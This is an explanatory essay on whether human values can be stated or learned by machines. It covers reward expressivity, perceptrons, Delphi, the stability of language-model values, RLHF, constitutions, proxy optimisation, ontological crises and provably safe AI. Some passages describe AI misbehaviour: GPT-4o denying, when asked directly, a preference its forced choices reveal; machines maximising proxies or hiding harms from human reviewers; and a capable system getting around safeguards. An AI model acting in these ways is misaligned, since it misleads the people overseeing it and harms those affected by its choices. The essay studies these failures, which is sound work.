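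Chang also said that AI models need a fundamental rewiring to recognise hard choices. Stephen Downes, a writer on education, objects that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities rather than simply assuming two. Even a system trained with a single score can learn to point out a hard choice. A trainer could give 1 point for "choose law", 1 for "choose philosophy", and 3 for "neither is better, and here is what each offers". This would rank the answers without ranking the careers. The trainer would still have to know which choices are hard, and this seems a bigger obstacle than the architecture.

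### A task that no simple reward can express

In *reinforcement learning*, a machine receives a number, called a reward, after each action and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected total reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts this hypothesis can encode only goals for which any two options can be compared, with one better than the other or both equally good.

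Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found that some tasks can't be expressed by a *Markov* reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. This is true even when all the options can be compared. Their simplest task has two states and two actions, and the machine has to act differently in the two states. For example, a robot might go back and forth between two hospital wards, serving tea or coffee on each. The manager wants the wards to get different drinks, but doesn't mind which gets which. T1 is the reward for serving tea on ward 1, C2 is the reward for serving coffee on ward 2, and so on.

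| Ward 1 | Ward 2 | Acceptable? | Reward per round | Teas and coffees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Coffee | Yes | T1 + C2 | 1 and 1 |
| Coffee | Tea | Yes | C1 + T2 | 1 and 1 |
| Tea | Tea | No | T1 + T2 | 2 and 0 |
| Coffee | Coffee | No | C1 + C2 | 0 and 2 |

No choice of rewards makes exactly the first two policies optimal:

1. Suppose both acceptable policies earn the highest possible reward, M. Together they earn 2M.
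2. The two unacceptable policies also earn 2M together, because they contain the same four rewards.
3. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M.
4. Therefore the unacceptable policies are optimal too.

Giving later rewards less weight doesn't help, because it changes each ward's weight in the same way for all four policies. Abel and colleagues add that the task can't be expressed no matter how the robot's actions affect where it goes next.

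The task has the same structure as the staircase light example, with two switches instead of ten. Its rule fits in one sentence, but the right action on one ward depends on the action on the other. A Markov reward scores each action separately.

Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small simulated environments, 200 at a time, and in nearly every setting rewards could express only some of the tasks. They also found an efficient method that produces a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or shows that none exists. But a designer may not know which environment the machine will face, and even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

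### Repairing the reward

The robot's problem is solved if it can remember the last drink it served and gets 1 point whenever the next drink is different and 0 otherwise. Serving tea on one ward and coffee on the other then earns a point on every visit after the first, while serving the same drink everywhere earns nothing.

Two numbers also work, as the last column of the table shows. If the robot must serve at least one tea and one coffee per round, only the acceptable policies qualify, whereas every policy serves two drinks in total. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several numbers can pick out any set of policies that, like these, specify one action for each state.

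Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the reward hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are complete records of what the machine observed and did. If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a suitable reward always exists, provided it can depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the increase in utility that step brings.

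A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, that adding the same first step to two histories never reverses the preference between them. The step may weaken or erase the preference, but only by a factor that depends on that step alone. The hospital manager breaks this condition because she prefers coffee on ward 2 if ward 1 got tea, and tea if ward 1 got coffee.

Some ordinary goals break the original four conditions too. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals that maximise one quantity while limiting another. Suppose the hospital wants as many drinks served as possible, with an average of at most two spills a day. Plan A serves 60 drinks with one spill, and plan B serves 100 with three, which is over the limit, so the hospital prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day whether to use the chosen plan or plan C, which serves 40 drinks with no spills. Mixing A with C averages 50 drinks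 and half a spill. Mixing B with C averages 70 drinks and one and a half spills, which is within the limit, so the hospital now prefers the mix with B. Independence rules out this reversal, so no utility function fits the goal, although a program can easily follow it by keeping two totals.

If people can't express a goal in one formal language, they may still be able to express it in another. The niece's preferences need two utility functions, and the robot needs memory or a second number. Programs can handle all of these, so the examples give no reason to think human concerns are uncomputable.

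### What richer languages don't solve

A richer language usually requires its users to specify more. If a robot chooses between two actions 30 times, it can produce over a billion sequences of actions, and a reward that depends on the whole history could treat each one differently. Abel and colleagues give this growth in the number of histories as a reason for studying Markov rewards. Sets of utility functions have a different drawback. Each function added to the niece's set can reduce but never increase the number of options she clearly prefers, so a machine that tried to include every reasonable point of view might rarely recommend anything.

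A history also leaves out what someone would have done in circumstances that never arose. Ruth may care whether Paul would have visited her if she had been the one in hospital, but the history can be the same whether or not he would have. Bowling and colleagues' framework therefore can't express a preference between the two cases, though a program that also took a causal model of Paul as input could.

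Preferences may also leave out the reasons behind them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values. Suppose Ruth and a cousin of Paul's both prefer visiting Paul to staying at home, Ruth because she is his friend and the cousin because he hopes to inherit Paul's house. A program given only this preference couldn't tell them apart. It could if it were also given the fact that the cousin would stop visiting if Paul willed the house to someone else. But even a complete list of preferences wouldn't state that Ruth's reason was friendship. A program that had to explain her visits would need some way to represent friendship as well as her preferences.

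## What neural networks represent of human values

A language model can explain at length why Ruth's visits to Paul express friendship, although no programmer has given it a definition of "friendship", "cruel" or "fair". Like every neural network, it is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. The program's instructions mostly multiply and add. Training on examples sets the weights, which store what the model has learned about friendship.

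### How a network learns a verdict

Rosenblatt's early networks, called *perceptrons*, show the principle on a small scale. Suppose one is trained to judge whether Ruth wronged Paul. It has a constant and a weight for each of three facts (she promised, she visited, an emergency prevented her), and all four numbers start at 0. For each case, it adds the constant to the weights of the facts that hold, and outputs "wrong" if the total is above 0. After a mistake, the training program adds 1 to the constant and to the weight of each fact that held if the answer should have been "wrong", and subtracts 1 from each if it should have been "not wrong".

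If the network goes through the six possible cases repeatedly, in the order below, it makes ten mistakes and then no more. The final weights are 1 for the promise, −2 each for the visit and the emergency, and 0 for the constant. The network's answers now follow the rule "promised, did not visit, no emergency", although nobody entered it.

If the trainer leaves out the last case because it seems too obvious, the network makes nine mistakes and ends up with the same weights but a constant of 1.

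| Case | Right answer | Total after training on all six | Total after training on the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised, stayed at home, no emergency | wrong | 1 | 2 |
| Promised, visited | not wrong | −1 | 0 |
| Promised, emergency prevented her | not wrong | −1 | 0 |
| No promise, visited | not wrong | −2 | −1 |
| No promise, emergency prevented her | not wrong | −2 | −1 |
| No promise, stayed at home, no emergency | not wrong | 0 | 1 |

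The second network gets all five of its examples right, but it outputs "wrong" for any stranger who stayed at home and never promised Paul anything.

Perceptrons this simple can't learn every rule. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that such perceptrons can't practicably tell whether an odd number of points are on, which is the rule for the staircase light. With two switches, either switch being up on its own has to bring the total above 0, so having both up brings it higher still, but the light should then be off. Adding *hidden units* between the input and the output solves this. One hidden unit can respond when at least one switch is up and another when both are, and the light is on when only the first responds. A method called backpropagation works out how each weight, including those of the hidden units, contributed to a mistake, so that training can correct them all.

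In the first stage of training, a program adjusts a language model's billions of weights so that the model gets better at predicting how a text continues. People's writing is full of verdicts, excuses and complaints, so predicting it well depends on learning what people tend to call cruel or unfair. Later stages adjust the weights further, using people's judgements of the model's answers.

### What the Dreyfus brothers expected

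When neural networks became popular again in the 1980s, Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed them as a possible end to the idea that every field must have a theory. By a theory they meant a set of context-free elements and the principles that relate them. They cited a network Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. A few of its hidden units roughly matched features people use, such as generation or nationality, but most matched nothing anyone could name.

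They also considered a reply in defense of theory. Every hidden unit responds to some set of inputs, so one could invent a name for each set and describe the whole network as a rule in those terms. The brothers answered that teaching the network one more example might change what its units respond to, so these features can't be the real structure of the subject. But that shows only that the features are provisional during training. Once training stops, the network follows a fixed rule, though Ruth couldn't use it because it would be stated in invented names.

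The brothers weren't optimistic about networks either, and wrote that networks might be getting "a deserved chance to fail". A useful network has to give new cases the same answer as old cases of the same type, but the old cases don't settle what counts as the same type. The network that answered "wrong" for strangers made a mistake by our standards. One could equally say that it had learned a different definition of "wrong" all along, as Kripke's *quus* differs from *plus*. A designer can limit how a network generalises, but then the good sense it shows is the designer's, and the network won't adapt to other contexts.

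They thought that a network might need the brain's size, structure and initial connections to share people's sense of what is reasonable. To learn from its own experience, it would also need human needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that could be injured. Language models have no such body, so how well they judge new cases is evidence for or against this prediction.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a neural network called Delphi to predict Americans' moral judgements. They started with a language model that could already answer common-sense questions, and trained it on 1.7 million judgements of short descriptions of everyday situations. Most of the people who supplied the judgements were educated, white and American. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save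 a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

Delphi's answers matched 92.8% of the human judgements that the researchers had held back from training. Those judgements came from the same collection as the training examples, so the result measures agreement on familiar kinds of case. Training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000 judgements, still produced 86.9% agreement. The underlying model therefore probably already contained much of what the task requires.

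To test how Delphi extended its judgements to new cases, the researchers wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple ones. One was ignoring a phone call from your boss during working hours, and another was ignoring it because you are in a meeting. Whenever an added detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's moved in the same direction, and 74.5% of the time it also moved by the right amount. A network can evidently handle cases where, as Dancy pointed out, a consideration that counts for an act in one situation counts against it in another.

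Delphi has no body and no needs, so these results count against the strongest form of the Dreyfus brothers' prediction. But they don't answer one of Hubert Dreyfus's questions, which is how a machine could tell which facts are relevant. Somebody had already decided that the meeting was worth mentioning and that the colour of the phone wasn't. When Ruth walks on to Paul's ward, she has to notice the untouched lunch for herself. A harder test would be to give Delphi a description of a whole evening on the ward and ask whether anyone had behaved badly.

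Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make. Its answer for eating with the left hand in India was "it is normal", although many people there find it offensive. The researchers also tested about 8,000 statements that a group of people has a human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but about 6% of those concerning people's economic status. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. They suggest that Delphi had learned both what people aspire to and how they actually treat one another.

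They then tried adding written rules. Their hybrid system splits a situation such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" into parts, gets Delphi's verdict on each, and applies ten general principles based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, including one against killing. It then chooses the verdict that leaves the fewest conflicts among all these judgements. The principles would be far too crude on their own, but they can catch gross mistakes the network makes on unusual cases.

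A network that matches people's judgements may also match their prejudices. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models share people's bias towards blaming driverless cars. This shared bias would count as a success in a study that measured agreement with the public.

### Whether the answers are stable

A program that agreed with people about Ruth would be of little use if it changed its verdict whenever someone rephrased the question. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested whether rewording changed the decisions of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose between two decisions in a series of ethically difficult medical cases, ten times for each version of the wording. The models departed from their usual decision less than 9% of the time when the wording changed but the meaning didn't, and about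 3% of the time when the wording stayed the same, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Reversing the ethical content of a case changed their decisions far more often.

Results for an older model, Llama-3.3-70B, were less reassuring. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model had to say which of two countries it preferred, either with no particular setting or while it was supposed to be writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The experiment covered 105 pairs of countries, six traits and five settings, with 20 repetitions of each combination, for a total of 63,000 answers per wording of the instructions. Changing the setting affected the answers far more than changing the wording did.

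People who write differently for a newspaper and for Reddit are usually adapting an opinion they already have. A language model has learned from millions of authors who disagree with one another, so there may be no single opinion behind its answers in different settings. Anyone who wants to know what the model "values" has to specify the setting first.

Surveys seem to be an especially poor way to find out which human values a model represents. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These trivial changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the average opinions of the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A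 researcher could easily mistake a model's response to the layout for Japanese or Brazilian values.

Two papers on whether a model's values change with the language of the question seem to conflict, but they could both be right. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that asking questions in a country's language moved a model's answers towards opinion in that country. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that the values a model reported in different languages had correlations of at least 0.954, close to the maximum of 1. But a correlation compares the pattern of answers, not their level. If a model rated every value half a point higher in French than in English, its answers in the two languages would still be perfectly correlated.

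*Knowing But Not Doing* also found that wording moderately affected how models described their own values, but had very little effect on their decisions in concrete scenarios. This is consistent with the medical study and suggests testing a model on cases instead of asking what it values.

The human answers that models learn from aren't perfectly stable either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a small survey in which the same people scored two versions of a request that differed only in wording. The average scores differed by 17.7 points on a scale of 1 to 100. But the survey used only two pairs of requests, and the difference was statistically significant for only one.

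### What researchers take values to be

Companies usually adjust a language model's behaviour by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program learns to give higher scores to the answers people would choose, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The method treats what people value as whatever makes them prefer one answer to another, and represents it with a single number for each answer.

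In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values, and found that 79% never define or describe values. Even so, 90% treat values as measurable, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% rely on maximising a utility function. Only 9% specify whose values the system should follow. One of these is the OpenAI paper that popularised training language models with human feedback. Its researchers wrote that they had aligned their model with a specific group of people, mostly the hired labellers and themselves, and not with "human values" in general.

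Smart and colleagues' choice of papers probably raised some of these figures. They looked only at work that cites four well-known papers, most of them about learning from human feedback. Philosophers and social scientists who think of values in other ways would be less likely to cite those papers. The readers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether it treated them as measurable. Still, a large and influential body of research seems to have assumed, often without argument, that a single number can represent values.

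### Values written as ordinary text

Developers can also describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language. Anthropic trains its Claude models on such a description, which it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic mostly gives reasons and asks for good judgement, but it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic says it uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, so it doesn't define them and relies instead on what Claude has already learned about how people use them.

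*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) objects to the whole approach. Suppose the text tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the ideas without giving the answers might do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which response is right. The paper argues that a model then falls back on patterns from its training, and that nobody can be sure it will interpret the word the same way next time.

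They also say that corrections can make things worse. If a developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the model may start refusing all medical questions. It's also impossible to tell a value from a slogan by the text alone. "Family values" may express a considered view about children, or only loyalty to a political side.

The first objection is partly a prediction about behaviour, so researchers can test it. The medical study found that three recent models made fairly consistent decisions when the wording changed. Edelman and colleagues worry more about whether a model interprets the same principle consistently across very different requests, which the study didn't test. The objection would also apply to a conscientious human tutor whose only instruction was to be helpful. We trust a good tutor for her judgement, and the question is how far a network's judgement deserves similar trust.

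Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which would specify what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, without deciding which values people should hold. In one method, people are interviewed about what they would pay attention to when making a particular decision. In one example, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for advice. People surveyed about their preferences would say whether they want ChatGPT to recommend an abortion, and people asked for principles might answer "pro-life" or "pro-choice". In the interview, people are instead asked what matters in wording the reply, and they may answer that it should be kind or supportive.

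The method can also record that one value improves on another. Honesty and tact can conflict, for example, but someone might come to see both as parts of respect for the listener, which can explain when each should take priority. Such a model could also record that Ruth visits Paul out of friendship, which a list of her preferences leaves out.

This structure organises values better than a list of slogans. But "kind", "supportive" and "respect" are evaluative words, and most of them are thick concepts of the kind that proved hard to define in the debate about shapelessness. In practice, a language model would still have to decide whether a particular reply is kind. The structure could make its mistakes easier to find, because a reader could see which value the model had applied. Edelman and colleagues accept that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

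### Predicting a verdict and grasping a value

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) responds to an early version of Delphi. The paper argues that even a very good model of this kind should give roughly the same results as a poll of the people who supplied its data, and that nobody could reasonably expect it to do more than mimic them or to acquire a general sense of ethics.

Part of this objection is about whose verdicts the network learns, and that part is plainly right. A network trained on verdicts from Paul's ward will classify Ruth as blameworthy, while one trained on her family's verdicts may classify her as excused. The other part is that mimicking people's verdicts doesn't amount to grasping the values behind them. If these are different abilities, and not two descriptions of the same one, a person who grasps a value should be able to do something that a mimic can't.

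One possible sign that a network does more than copy people's values is the ability to judge unfamiliar cases, and Delphi could do a fair amount of that. Another is the ability to give reasons. Language models do that easily, but a fluent explanation may have little to do with what produced the verdict. A better sign is the ability to tell that one's teachers are mistaken. Someone brought up among people who thought slavery was fair can use other things they taught him about fairness to see that it isn't. Delphi's answers about the rights people "should" have were less prejudiced than its answers about the rights people have, which is a small sign of something similar. But the training text contained such ideals too, so Delphi may have copied them as well.

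A successful network resembles McDowell's observer on the ward, except that it can predict what people will call cruel next. It also differs from her in having learned from text in which insiders constantly explain their objections. Delphi's situations also contain evaluative language, such as shouting in a library because you are mad at the librarian "for no good reason". Delphi's success therefore doesn't show that cruel or rude acts share a pattern that *descriptive* words can state. Testing that would require descriptions without evaluative words and a network that had never read a moral argument.

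Some people would say that grasping kindness requires being moved by it. On that view, no number of correct answers could show that a network grasps it. The dispute would then shift from how accurately the network represents Paul's concerns to whether it has concerns of its own.

### Whether a model's words refer to anything

A more radical objection is that a model trained only on text doesn't represent anything, because its words aren't connected to the world. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus learns to predict the messages that two stranded people send each other, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of them itself. It can manage small talk. But when that person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus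 can't give a useful answer because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

The prediction at the end of the story now looks wrong, because language models often give useful advice about objects they have never encountered. They have read far more than two people's messages, and written text contains a lot of information about objects like sticks. But the philosophical point doesn't depend on the prediction, because an octopus that happened to send good advice might still not mean anything by it.

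Kripke proposed that a name refers to someone through a chain of speakers. Putnam made a similar point about ordinary words. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen have argued that a language model's words may refer in the same way, because the model learned them from text by people whose words refer.

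One can object that a speaker joins Kripke's chain by intending to use the name as others do, and that it's doubtful whether a model intends anything. But the answer at least shows that reference doesn't require direct experience. The doctor who has never felt pain refers to Paul's pain when she writes about it in his notes. A language model may not know what the pain is like any better than she does, but it could still predict that Paul's nurses will call it cruel to refuse him morphine.

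### What a model represents and what it pursues

Even a perfect representation of human values wouldn't determine which outcomes a model's own choices favour. A blackmailer, for example, needs to know what his victim cares about, and a language model may use what it has learned about cruelty to write a convincing villain.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how 23 models choose between outcomes. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", presented them in pairs, and told each model to answer only "A" or "B". They then gave every outcome an average utility and a spread, to allow for inconsistent answers. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and the difference in their utilities varies with a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

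Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles 25% of the time. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

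The format of the test makes that conclusion less secure. Ruth's niece preferred neither law nor philosophy, but a test that allows only "A" or "B" as answers can't record a lack of preference. Khan and colleagues found that the main results didn't hold when the test also allowed indifference as an answer. Smart and colleagues question whether it is surprising that models behave as utility theory requires, since researchers train them to maximise a score.

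Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple calculation on a network's internal activity could predict its utilities, and that it worked better in larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the network uses that information to make choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but many answers still didn't match the utilities.

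The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that if someone asks the model directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's. It can therefore represent the common view that lives matter equally while making choices that conflict with it. The forced choices may reveal the model's actual preferences, or it may have no settled preference and answer differently depending on the kind of question. In either case, the model was choosing between sentences, which is weak evidence of what it would do if it could affect anyone's life.

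Training can change such choices. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, using profiles based on US census data, and retrained a model to match the assembly's choices. This reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios it wasn't trained on. The model could presumably still describe the opinions it no longer favoured, much as Ruth's sister can explain why Paul blames Ruth.

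## What follows for machines if values cannot be stated in full

Nobody has written down the rule behind Paul's verdict on Ruth, but a neural network trained on enough of his verdicts might predict his next one. What a machine would miss therefore depends on the sense in which values cannot be "captured".

| If values are not | A machine could not represent | It could still represent |
|---|---|---|
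| determined by the facts | A difference in value between two cases with the same facts | All the facts, including what everyone thinks about them |
| computable | The right verdict in every case, since any program would sometimes give a wrong answer or none | The right verdict in many cases, perhaps nearly all those people actually face |
| codifiable | A complete rule that people could read and check | Rules with gaps, and perhaps every verdict, using a learned program that nobody can read |
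| specified | Values by following a definition, until somebody writes one | Whatever it can learn from examples or by asking people |

If the facts didn't determine values, people would have the same problem as machines. Paul couldn't tell which of two identical Ruths had done wrong unless he could detect wrongness without relying on the facts. Uncomputable values might cause trouble only in odd cases, like Ruth's promise to visit if a certain program eventually stops.

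It is much more likely than not that human values can't be codified in full, and nobody has done it yet. If they can't, engineers must give a machine either a description with gaps or a learned one that nobody can check for gaps. How much the gaps matter depends partly on how strongly the machine optimizes for that description.

### Maximising an incomplete description

Suppose a hospital manager has to split a budget of 10 between treatment (x) and company for lonely patients like Paul (y). The true value of a split is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. She can measure treatment but not company, so she gives a machine a simplified goal, or *proxy*, which is to maximise √x. The machine spends everything on treatment, which gives a true value of √10, or 3.16. An even split would have given 4.47.

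The loss can be much worse if patients can't do without company. The last column below uses natural logarithms, which fall without limit as a number approaches zero.

| Treatment (x) | Company (y) | √x + √y | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.19 | −4.61 |

A machine that counts only treatment scores each row higher than the one above it. With square roots, the loss can't exceed 1.31, but with logarithms it has no limit.

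Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that:

1. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
2. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another.
3. The proxy leaves out at least one attribute, and rises with each attribute it includes.
4. The machine pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

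If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could still raise its score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute and putting it into one that counts.

Reaching a minimum doesn't always cause unlimited loss. For that, the theorem requires two more conditions. The first is *compactness*, which means roughly that however low a standard the person sets, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that standard. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The square-root example fails the second condition because spending on company can't go below 0, where the total is still 3.16. The logarithm example meets both conditions if we measure company by ln y, which has no lowest value.

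In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that these conditions don't quite identify when proxies do harm. Maximising a proxy can improve things even when compactness holds. The square-root example is similar if the hospital starts by spending only 2 on each item and leaves the rest of its budget unused. Its starting value is then 2.83, so the machine's 3.16 is an improvement. Compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, but a proxy can still do harm in such cases.

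Neth suggests a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and any possible world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than when they started, though perhaps not by much. With square roots and equal spending, the hospital meets this condition if it starts with more than 2.5 on each item.

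Sometimes a proxy does no harm. If a unit of company were always worth twice as much as a unit of treatment, a machine that counted only company would still spend the budget perfectly. All these results also concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. The NeurIPS reviewers' summary for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) raised a concern about how well the theorem applies to real systems. But Neth points out that Leo Gao and colleagues found similar curves in 2023 when they trained systems against a simplified reward model. The true score rose for a while and then fell as the proxy score kept rising.

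### Naming everything is not enough

Suppose the manager adds company to the machine's goal but gets its importance wrong, so the machine maximises 10√x + √y. It spends about 9.9 on treatment and 0.1 on company, and the true value is only 3.46. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in general. It proves that even a machine whose goal rises with everything people care about can push the world to the worst of the efficient compromises, those where no attribute can rise without another falling. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic*, a summary of the work, gives the example of a restaurant machine whose goal includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

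The result shows that such goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. The summary states this limit and adds that some of the goals in its proofs are unnatural. Still, the result undermines the idea that a complete list of values would be enough to make a machine safe, because the machine must also trade those values off correctly.

Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how hard machines optimise. One design, called a *quantilizer*, ranks the things a person might ordinarily do by the proxy and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. If ordinary managers were equally likely to choose any split of the budget, the top tenth of splits would put between 9 and 10 into treatment. The average true value would be about 3.75 with square roots, compared with 3.16 for a full maximiser. With logarithms it would be 1.25, so the average loss would no longer be unlimited. But the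 design depends on ordinary choices being mostly harmless.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The machine could leave everything its goal doesn't mention unchanged, though it's hard to protect a long list of things nobody has named. Or people could keep changing the proxy. If the hospital spends 8 units on treatment and 2 on company, moving one unit from treatment to company gains 0.32 from company and loses 0.18 from treatment, so the manager should tell the machine to favour company for a while. They prove that people can keep improving things this way if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to respond.

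Neth objects that the manager would need to measure how much company matters, and she used a proxy because she couldn't measure it. The manager could instead stop the machine whenever things got worse. That requires less knowledge, but she might notice the harm late or blame it on something else.

### When the machine's picture of the world changes

Even a fully stated goal can become useless to a machine that starts describing the world differently. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an *ontology* is the set of things and states in a machine's model of the world. Suppose engineers define warmth by the movement of atoms and tell a machine to keep a room warm. If the machine adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic or clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in its model.

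De Blanc's proposed remedy is to translate the states of the new model into states of the old one, then apply the old goal to the translation. He looked for translations in both directions that would let each model predict what the other predicts, including what the machine would see. He tried this on a machine that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. A search program produced this translation:

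| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The machine therefore goes to position 5, the new right-hand end, which seems right. But if its goal had been to stand at position 3, the translation would give position 4 a value of 1 and position 3 a value of about one half, so the machine would go to position 4. Whether that is right depends on why someone wanted it at position 3, and the two models don't contain this reason. Position 4 is correct if they wanted it next to the right-hand end, but not if they wanted it three places from the left.

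De Blanc presented his method as a starting point. It covers only models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones.

### Finding what people's concerns refer to

People also understand what they care about through their own picture of the world, which may differ from a machine's. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people mostly care about things they infer rather than observe. Paul can see Ruth's visits, but he infers her friendship. He wants her to really be his friend, and a perfect imitation of friendship wouldn't satisfy him. A machine that models Ruth as a collection of cells has to work out which features of those cells, if any, amount to being his friend.

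Sometimes nothing in the world matches what a person values. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, a machine can't make them happy, and convincing the person that the ghosts are happy wouldn't fulfil the wish either.

A machine can't reliably learn people's values by asking them to compare possible worlds, because they can inspect only a small part of each. Wentworth imagines a machine that shows people pictures of different worlds. They reject worlds where news reports show mass graves, but miss the killings in worlds where nobody reports them. The machine may learn that people want killings kept out of the news. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* explains that a machine relying only on such feedback will satisfy people's estimates of their values rather than the values themselves. Asking people to compare actions is no safer, since they would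 have to predict the effects of each action. They might not understand the proposed action either, just as someone from before modern science couldn't understand a proposal for genetic engineering.

In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth describes a research plan built around the hope that people and machines will often find the same patterns useful. Studying one tree teaches you about other trees, so even an alien might develop the concept of a tree. If he is right, a machine's model may already contain much of what people care about, and engineers would have to find it there instead of defining it themselves.

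This seems more promising for trees than for friendship, where people disagree about what counts. It also doesn't help when somebody stops believing in ghosts, because they might decide to honour the dead in another way or drop the wish. Both seem reasonable, so a machine that chose between them would be making a value judgement for the person.

### Proving that a machine is safe

Engineers could set aside the task of describing everything people value and try to prove that a machine won't cause particular harms. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general framework for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts, which we can illustrate with a machine that controls Paul's morphine:

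| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the machine affects the world | How each dose affects Paul's breathing |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The chance that he stops breathing today is below one in a million |
| Verifier | Shows that the machine meets the specification, according to the world model | A proof that no sequence of doses breaks the limit |

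The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where possible, but it doesn't have to be complete.

The limit on breathing uses only descriptive words, so it doesn't require a theory of everything Paul cares about. But the machine could meet it by giving him no morphine and leaving him in agony. Engineers could add limits on pain, confusion and addiction, but they couldn't prove they had thought of everything. A limit on cruelty or humiliation would be much harder to write because those words are evaluative.

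In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues for a stronger guarantee, in which the laws of physics would make a given harm impossible however intelligent the machine was. This would address the worry that a very capable machine might get around an ordinary safeguard. But the guarantee would protect people only from harms that somebody has defined, and only if the proof describes the physical situation correctly.

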